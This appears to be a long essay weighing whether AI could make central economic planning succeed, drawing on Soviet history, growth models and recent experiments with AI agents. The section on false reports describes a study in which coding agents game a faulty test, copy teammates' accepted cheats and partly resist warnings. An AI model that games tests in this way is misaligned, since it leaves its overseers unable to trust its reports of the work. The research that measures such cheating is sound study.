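Streetwise Professor applies the same reasoning to Sandbu's planner, which is supposed to learn what people want from the prices they pay. If AI allocates the goods instead, people stop making those purchases, and the planner loses its source of data. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument in a 2023 article, *The Use of Algorithms in Society*. He wrote that algorithms often beat human judgment where they have plenty of data, but have trouble predicting how people will influence one another or which preferences people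 are hiding.

A planner could answer part of this by experimenting. It could launch a new tape player in ten cities and see who buys it, as large companies do. It could also keep a market in consumer goods, as Mises allowed. That market would still produce data on what people want, but it would reveal much less about what an untried machine or factory is worth. The planner would also have to fund ideas that it expected to fail. Morita launched the Walkman against his company's wishes, and in a market economy an inventor whose company refuses can look for another backer.

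American electricity markets combine central calculation with private knowledge. Generating companies submit offers to sell power and buyers submit bids, for each location and sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. A regional operator feeds these into an optimization program that decides which power stations will run. This comes close to what Lange wanted, and the program even handles the all-or-nothing choice of whether to start up a power station. But the offers still come from companies that own the power stations and lose money if they get their costs wrong.

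It is harder to say whether AI could also replace the owners' judgment. The Cosmos Institute doubts it. Its essay argues that a bank manager senses that a borrower is in trouble from cues she could never list, and cares about getting it right because her reputation is at stake. The essay acknowledges that computers now drive cars, even though Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made tacit knowledge famous, thought nobody could replace a driver's skill with theory. But it argues that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, while markets depend on interpreting other people. One reader of the essay answered that predictions about what AI cannot do have "not had a great decade". The same reader accepted the case against total planning but thought society could still become much more centralized.

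The reader makes the stronger argument, because what AI cannot yet do is a poor basis for a long-range forecast. A University at Buffalo blog post goes further and suggests that AIs lack the right information to plan an economy and always will. The argument about exchange does not need such a prediction. If nobody has yet tried to sell a product, the information does not exist for any planner to collect, however intelligent.

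Acemoglu raises the different problem that a government may use information to harm people, and better information might make the harm worse. He writes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved. Using AI to locate the grain exactly would not have changed the government's aims.

### False reports, from people and from AI

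The Soviet managers Berliner studied overstated their output in reports because their bonuses depended on it. AI could check such reports against electricity use, deliveries or photographs. A planner might also replace the managers with AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents would receive no bonuses.

Agents can still cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. One test for each program was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

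Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. But when Vaid added a sentence telling agents only that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

Cheating also spread. Agents in a team could see one another's submissions and whether each was marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

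Inspection prevented less cheating than a planner might hope. In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after a teammate posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

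The pattern looks like the "family relationship" in Soviet factories, though the causes are different. Soviet accountants shared in the bonuses, while the agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and a teammate's code also showed them how to pass the test. The agents were easier to catch than a factory that reports nails it never made, because they did not hide what they had done and the reviewer could read it.

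Vaid's results also give a planner some reason for hope. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A government can test an AI before relying on its reports, which Gosplan could hardly do with a factory director. But the experiments covered only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. An agent that reports a faulty test may behave differently when its job is to get more steel for a factory.

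### One coordinator or many agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the experiment most favourable to central control. It compared a single AI agent serving every user with a team of agents, one for each user. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings, all of which required users to share something scarce.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight, but the computing budget was too small to run every job. The researchers explained their deadlines and what would happen if a job did not finish, and the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. In the second, software developers competed to get their fixes into a release. In the third, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar and rebook the patients they displaced.

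The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the percentage of the best achievable value. The third row covers scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. It shows the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
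|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

The separate agents in the table could send each other messages. Without messages, they achieved 7 percent of the best value on the computing budget with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and trips, a coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

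Larger teams often failed because most of their members did nothing. When the number of researchers rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the meals and trips setting, agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs, according to an AI judge. Paliskara and colleagues had not checked the judge against human judgment, and they did not establish that these claims caused the poor results.

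In the clinic tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, separate agents did almost as well as the coordinator when each patient explained everything in one call, scoring 92.8 percent to the coordinator's 96.8. When the facts arrived in pieces, the separate agents scored 56.9 percent and the coordinator 92.6. This seems to contradict Hayek, but the coordinator had taken all the calls itself, so the experiment had already given it the dispersed knowledge that Hayek's planner would first have to collect.

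The researchers' agents also had no prices. They could plead with each other over the computing budget, but a researcher with an urgent job could not pay another to wait. And the users described their needs honestly, so the coordinator never had to deal with someone who called every job urgent. Paliskara and colleagues compared a well-informed planner with an unorganized group, which is a fair test of how to set up office software but provides little evidence about markets.

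Simple changes often removed the coordinator's lead. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator, which did not get those instructions, succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had an extra agent as leader, with instructions to rank jobs by value, even when the leader could only give advice. The agents mainly needed a shared rule for setting priorities, which they could follow without handing over every decision.

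Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found another way for separate agents to fail. Sixteen agents each had a job to run on one of two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained in the last round, when server A could complete six and server B two. The agents had just learned that A was working again after a failure. Every agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. An agent that chose B would certainly have succeeded.

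The agents were copies of the same model and had received identical information, so they made the same choice. When agents running on two other models were each given a different, unexplained number, they spread out across the servers and completed more jobs. People in a market differ in what they know and want, and Hayek's argument relies on those differences. If everyone takes advice from the same AI, as Acemoglu feared, decisions that look decentralized could all go wrong together.

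The best arrangement also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups with equal computing power. Central coordination improved performance by 80.8 percent on a financial reasoning task, while decentralized coordination improved web browsing by 9.2 percent. On planning tasks that had to be done step by step, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

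### AI agents that trade

AI may make both planning and bargaining easier. In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell for about seventy people, and in a week they closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. If agents can negotiate small transactions that people would not bother with, more of the economy could run through markets.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and tests how much information such agents need. In one of its markets, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price, and a buyer and seller traded if the bid at least matched the asking price. Some agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost, while others knew everyone's exact values and costs.

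Full information often reduced the gains from trade. With agents running Claude Opus 5.5, the gains fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum, and with xAI's Grok 4.7, from 97.4 to 62.1 percent. The agents used what they knew to demand better prices. Suppose a buyer values a good at 80 and it costs the seller 40. A buyer who knows the seller's cost might bid 45, and a seller who knows the buyer's value might ask for 75. They fail to trade, although any price between 40 and 80 would have left both better off.

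More detail helped some models in other settings. When two agents bartered goods, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1 to 85.6 percent of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8 percent. The auctions still support part of Hayek's case, since traders with only rough information about one another captured nearly all the available gains. A planner who collected and published everyone's exact costs could have reduced those gains.

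Prices can also combine what different agents know. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents received different private information and then traded in a prediction market, where the price reflects how likely an event is. The typical market combined the information well in the easier cases. It did worse when agents had to reason about what others believed about others' beliefs, which is similar to a limit found in people. Newer models did better in the easier cases but still failed in the hardest, where prices stayed near 50 percent rather than moving toward the wrong answer. Markets of AI traders may therefore share some of the strengths and weaknesses of human markets.

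### What small simulations leave out

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a simulated planner outperformed a simulated market in all fifteen artificial economies. Each economy had 150 sectors and ten regions. The paper scores each system by a loss that combines unmet needs, inequality, pollution, corruption and several other harms. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading.

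The author, Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero, then explains why this proves so little. The planner knew which industries supplied which others, while the market's firms did not use that information. The program set the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. The simulation had only 140 firms for 150 sectors, so some goods were bound to have no producer, and no entrepreneur could enter to make them. In a typical economy, 40.7 percent of sectors had no firm. The paper also includes a test in which lying to the planner brought no benefit, but Fernández Salguero had chosen penalties that deterred the particular exaggeration he was testing.

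The experiments with AI agents have the same weakness in a milder form. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as success, such as a booked patient or a finished job. In an economy, people disagree about what is worth producing and change their minds when they see something new. None of the experiments lets an agent invent a product, build a factory or go bankrupt, and none includes a ruler who puts weapons ahead of consumer goods.

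They are also tiny. Running the 74 scenarios in the main part of Paliskara and colleagues' experiment once, with a team of Opus 5 agents, took about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), or about 46 million per scenario, for groups of at most 52 agents. This computation will get cheaper, but the Soviet economy had about 12 million products, and nobody knows whether a method that works for sixteen researchers would work for millions of factories and households that keep changing.

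None of these experiments measures growth either, which was the subject of the Soviet forecasts. A planner that makes better use of existing workers and machines raises output, but only until it has removed the waste. If AI planning raised output from the same resources by 20 percent over ten years, annual growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher for that decade. Growth would then fall back unless the country also kept finding better uses for its capital.

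## Can AI keep a heavily investing state growing? Claims and evidence, 2017 to 2026

AI might also raise a centralized state's growth for much longer than better planning could. The Soviet Union kept investing heavily but ran short of workers to operate its new machines. If machines could do that work too, a state planner that held down consumption and invested the rest might keep the economy growing fast. This argument rests on economic models of AI and growth that have appeared since 2017. Economists built them mostly with market economies in mind, so applying them to a command economy requires a further inference.

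### Machines that supply labour

Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output, because a country could build a second copy of each factory. Soviet planners could double their capital stock but not their workforce, so each new machine tended to add less than the last.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines can do everything a worker does. If K is equipment, L is human labour and M is the labour that AI and robots supply, output is

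Y = F(K, L + M).

A state can build M as well as K. Suppose it starts with 100 million workers. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.4, giving each worker eight times as much equipment raised output by only 54 percent. If the state also builds enough AI and robots to do the work of another 700 million people, output rises eightfold whatever the elasticity, because the amount of equipment per unit of labour stays the same.

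Machine workers cost money too. In the version with a Cobb-Douglas function, they are worth building once

capital per human worker > cost of a machine worker × α ÷ (1 − α),

where α is the weight on capital. With a weight of one-third, capital per worker has to exceed half the cost of a machine that replaces one person. If that machine costs $400,000, the threshold is $200,000. A country that has invested heavily for decades should reach it sooner. From then on, an efficient planner puts a third of any new capital into equipment and two-thirds into machine workers, and the returns stop falling.

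The economy then approaches a growth rate of

investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate.

In the earlier Soviet example, each year a rouble of capital produced 0.4 roubles of output and 3 percent of capital wore out. Investing 28 percent of output therefore made capital grow 8.2 percent a year, but only for a while. With machine workers, output grows as fast as capital, so both can keep growing 8.2 percent a year for as long as the investment continues. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that if the machines also keep improving, growth gets faster every year.

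### How much waste heavy investment could offset

In the earlier calculation, the Soviet Union's higher investment share, 30 percent of output against America's 16, eventually raises output per worker by 37 percent and then has no further effect. If machines did all the work in both countries, and each unit of capital produced 0.4 units of output, the Soviet economy would grow 9 percent a year and the American economy 3.4 percent. If the Soviet economy started at half the size of the American one, it would overtake it in about thirteen years, roughly half the time in Samuelson's fastest scenario.

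Waste would also matter more, because badly used machines build fewer new machines as well as producing less of everything else. If the planners got only 0.2 units of output from each unit of capital, their economy would grow 3 percent a year and fall behind.

The table compares an economy that invests 30 percent of output with one that invests 16 percent. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which the weight on capital equals the share of tasks that machines do.

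| Share of tasks machines do | Long-run effect of the higher investment | Relative efficiency at which the heavy investor only breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | Output per worker 1.4 times as high | 81 percent |
| Three-quarters | Output per worker 6.6 times as high | 62 percent |
| All | Faster growth every year | 53 percent |

So automation makes forced investment far more effective, but a planner who is half as efficient still loses. The large gain in the middle row would also take many decades.

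A market economy might not stay at 16 percent either. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) takes a benchmark from simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which households choose how much to save. Once machines can do all the work, returns on investment are so high that households invest 56 percent of output without compulsion. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and 10 percent of the stock wears out, so annual growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18 percent. A state that forced the investment share up to 70 percent would grow by 25 percent a year, which is still faster, but its lead would be proportionally smaller.

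Real households may behave differently. Trammell and Korinek point out that higher returns can raise or lower saving, and that saving also depends on who owns the capital, since retirees may prefer to spend. The 18 percent is also uncertain, because Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of how much output a unit of fully automated capital would produce if that capital included mines and power stations as well as robots.

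### Tasks and materials that stay scarce

All this assumes that machines can do every task. Suppose each new house needs a factory-made kit and a human inspection. If inspectors can approve only 100,000 houses a year, making a million kits a year leads to no more approved houses than making 100,000. Aghion and colleagues call tasks like the inspection "weak links". As long as such tasks are essential and only people can do them, returns to added capital fall just as they did before.

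The effect is already visible in computing. Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity has obviously not risen in proportion.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links limit growth. They estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, 87 percent of TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, since improving them at their existing tasks contributed little by itself. That ought to worry anyone hoping to copy the Soviet method, because Soviet planners often put more machines beside the same workers.

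In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. These estimates are preliminary, and the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Latham-Proença gets much faster growth from partial automation, 7.7 percent a year if machines take over half of the tasks people now do and 12.1 percent if they take over three-quarters. He assumes that plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another, while Jones and Tonetti allow much less of this.

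Land and raw materials could be weak links even if no human task is. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to matter much soon, because natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income and the world uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches it as sunlight. But growth depends heavily on the exact resource share. If the economy growing 8.2 percent a year had no technological progress, its capital would still be growing about 6 percent a year after a hundredfold increase with a resource share of 5 percent, but only about 1.5 percent with a share of 20 percent. Resource problems can also begin long before a resource runs out, as they did in Soviet coal mining.

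### Which causes of the Soviet slowdown AI would remove

Weitzman argued that Soviet growth slowed because factories could not easily replace workers with machines. If he was right, AI labour would remove the cause of the slowdown, because a country can accumulate computing power faster than people, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out. AI would also fill the jobs that Allen found vacant in Soviet factories.

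A low elasticity may be ordinary. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young of about 0.4 to 0.5, close to Weitzman's figure for Soviet industry. Market economies evidently kept growing despite it by improving their technology, at a rate Trammell and Korinek put at about 2 percent a year. So even if the Soviet elasticity was low, it is hard to explain Soviet growth without considering innovation.

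If the main trouble was that planning stifled innovation, the answer from the models is less obvious. A state with machine workers could keep growing without inventing anything, by building more of the same machines, but it would be competing with economies whose machines improve. In the earlier example of two fully automated economies, the one investing 30 percent starts at half the size of the one investing 16 percent. If the heavy investor's technology stands still while the other's advances 2 percent a year, the heavy investor grows faster for about 22 years, reaches roughly 77 percent of the other's output, and then loses ground permanently. If it can copy the new technology promptly, it overtakes the other economy.

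That example depends entirely on copying, which the Soviet Union did well at first and less well later. The models also treat output as a single good, so a hundred times as many tractors of a 1970 design would count as a hundredfold increase in output, even though hardly anyone would want them.

Adopting AI late would also lower an economy's income. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, an economy that automates ten years behind schedule ends the transition with only about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. A planner who could order every ministry to automate at once might avoid the delay, but Soviet ministries held up Glushkov's computer network.

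### Discovery and decentralized experiment

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that central direction works when a country is catching up and the technology to copy is known, but fails at the frontier, where nobody knows what will work. His Soviet example is Zelenograd, a city near Moscow that the government built to rival Silicon Valley. It had capable scientists, but officials in Moscow decided what they worked on. In California, engineers who disagreed with their employer left for another firm, and many companies tried different ideas at once.

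Frey sees the same pattern in milder cases. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones because manufacturers and suppliers coordinated closely. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes, while American firms concentrated on new products. This worked well for Japan until software start-ups began to matter more than refined hardware. French planners likewise coped while progress was steady and predictable, but struggled when computers made it unpredictable.

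These are selected cases, and Japan's stagnation also had other causes. But they fit the innovation account of the Soviet slowdown and explain why the same institutions could do well in one decade and badly in another.

AI may do the research itself. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI ran as efficiently as the human brain, the AI chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A state could then make more discoveries by buying more chips, which is the sort of task planners are good at.

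Whether this would speed up growth depends on how much extra research effort speeds up progress, relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists express this as a ratio. If machines do the research but people still do the production, growth takes off only when the ratio is above 1. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate of about one-third for the economy as a whole. At that ratio, with the population growing 1 percent a year, automating research raises long-run growth in output per head only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. The ratio for semiconductors may be about 5, and for software it also seems to be above 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how progress in chips and in software could speed each other up, though *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the conditions for explosive growth by this route "demanding".

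Frey doubted that AI would discover much soon. He wrote that language models "default to statistical consensus", and that one trained in 1633 would have placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Later evidence counts against this part of his argument. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

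His argument about institutions holds up better because it doesn't depend on a shortage of clever people. Unlike a proof, which anyone can check once it exists, a new product or production method has to succeed with customers and in factories, and somebody has to decide when to stop paying for the failures. Trammell and Korinek raise the related possibility that even a huge number of virtual researchers would run short of information from the real economy. In a state whose factories misreport their results, those researchers would also be working from bad data.

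Frey does not consider one argument in the planner's favor. Private firms innovate to earn profits that last until a competitor overtakes them. Aghion and colleagues show that if AI makes each innovation obsolete quickly enough, firms may stop paying for the human part of the research, and growth could slow or even end. A government that funds research directly doesn't need those profits. But governments in market economies also fund research, so this argument supports public laboratories more than a command economy.

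### Who pays for AI in 2026

Private companies in the United States pay for most recorded AI investment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, about 2.4 percent of American GDP in 2025. Some of this spending is abroad, and some is unrelated to AI. Still, nobody forced American households to consume less to pay for it, which weakens the assumption that only a state can raise investment quickly.

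American private investment in AI companies, a different measure, was $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China (CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*). These figures leave out most of what the Chinese state contributes. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) estimates that government guidance funds, which channel public money into favoured industries, put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023 (Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026)). That total, spread over more than two decades, is still well below American private investment in 2025 alone. The American government's own AI contracts and grants came to only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

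The gap between American and Chinese AI is much narrower in results than in money. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, where people compare models' answers. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Robots matter as much as chips for M, because an economy full of virtual office workers would still need physical work such as bricklaying.

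Frey would expect a state-guided economy to follow the leader closely and cheaply, because copying costs less than exploring. Uncounted Chinese spending could also help explain the small gap. It is hard to credit the planners with all of China's success, since Frey notes that the most innovative Chinese firms tend to lack strong political connections, and he gives the example of DeepSeek, a private start-up.

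He also worries about AI centralization in a few large American firms. In 2025 he wrote that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70 percent of the commercial market for language models. That lead was less secure than it looked, because by September 2026 their rival Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, on Todd's figures. Nvidia's share of the chips, which Frey put at 92 percent, is more secure because all these companies depend on it.

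### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts that extend steep trends have done well in AI, despite the many failed predictions of when one economy would overtake another. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress.

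| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32 percent by end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23 percent by end of 2026 | 53 percent by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | 2026 |

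Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most people's. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Assuming regression to the mean had worked tolerably for national growth rates, but here it made the forecasts worse. Eighteen months is a short test, and the misses are not independent, since a single burst of progress could make all of these forecasts too low.

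Like the Soviet trend, the AI trend comes partly from piling up inputs. If the four companies' capital spending kept rising 84 percent a year, it would exceed half of America's 2025 GDP by 2031, so its growth has to slow, much as the growth of Soviet capital did. But AI has also become much more efficient. According to an estimate cited in World Commerce Review, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Soviet industry had no comparable gains, which is a good reason not to treat the two extrapolations alike.

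Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Forecasters disagree about what comes next, and those who correctly predicted AI's performance on mathematics tests could still be wrong about growth. In the mildest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the case for growth ten times faster than today's and finds that standard models generally predict it once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks.

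None of the forecasts that Todd scored addressed which economic system would gain. A forecaster who wants to answer that has to predict the difference between two growth rates, as Samuelson did. If AI raises growth from 5 to 10 percent in a heavily investing state and from 3 to 8 percent in a market economy, both countries get rich much sooner, but the year when the first overtakes the second hardly changes, because the difference is still 2 percentage points.
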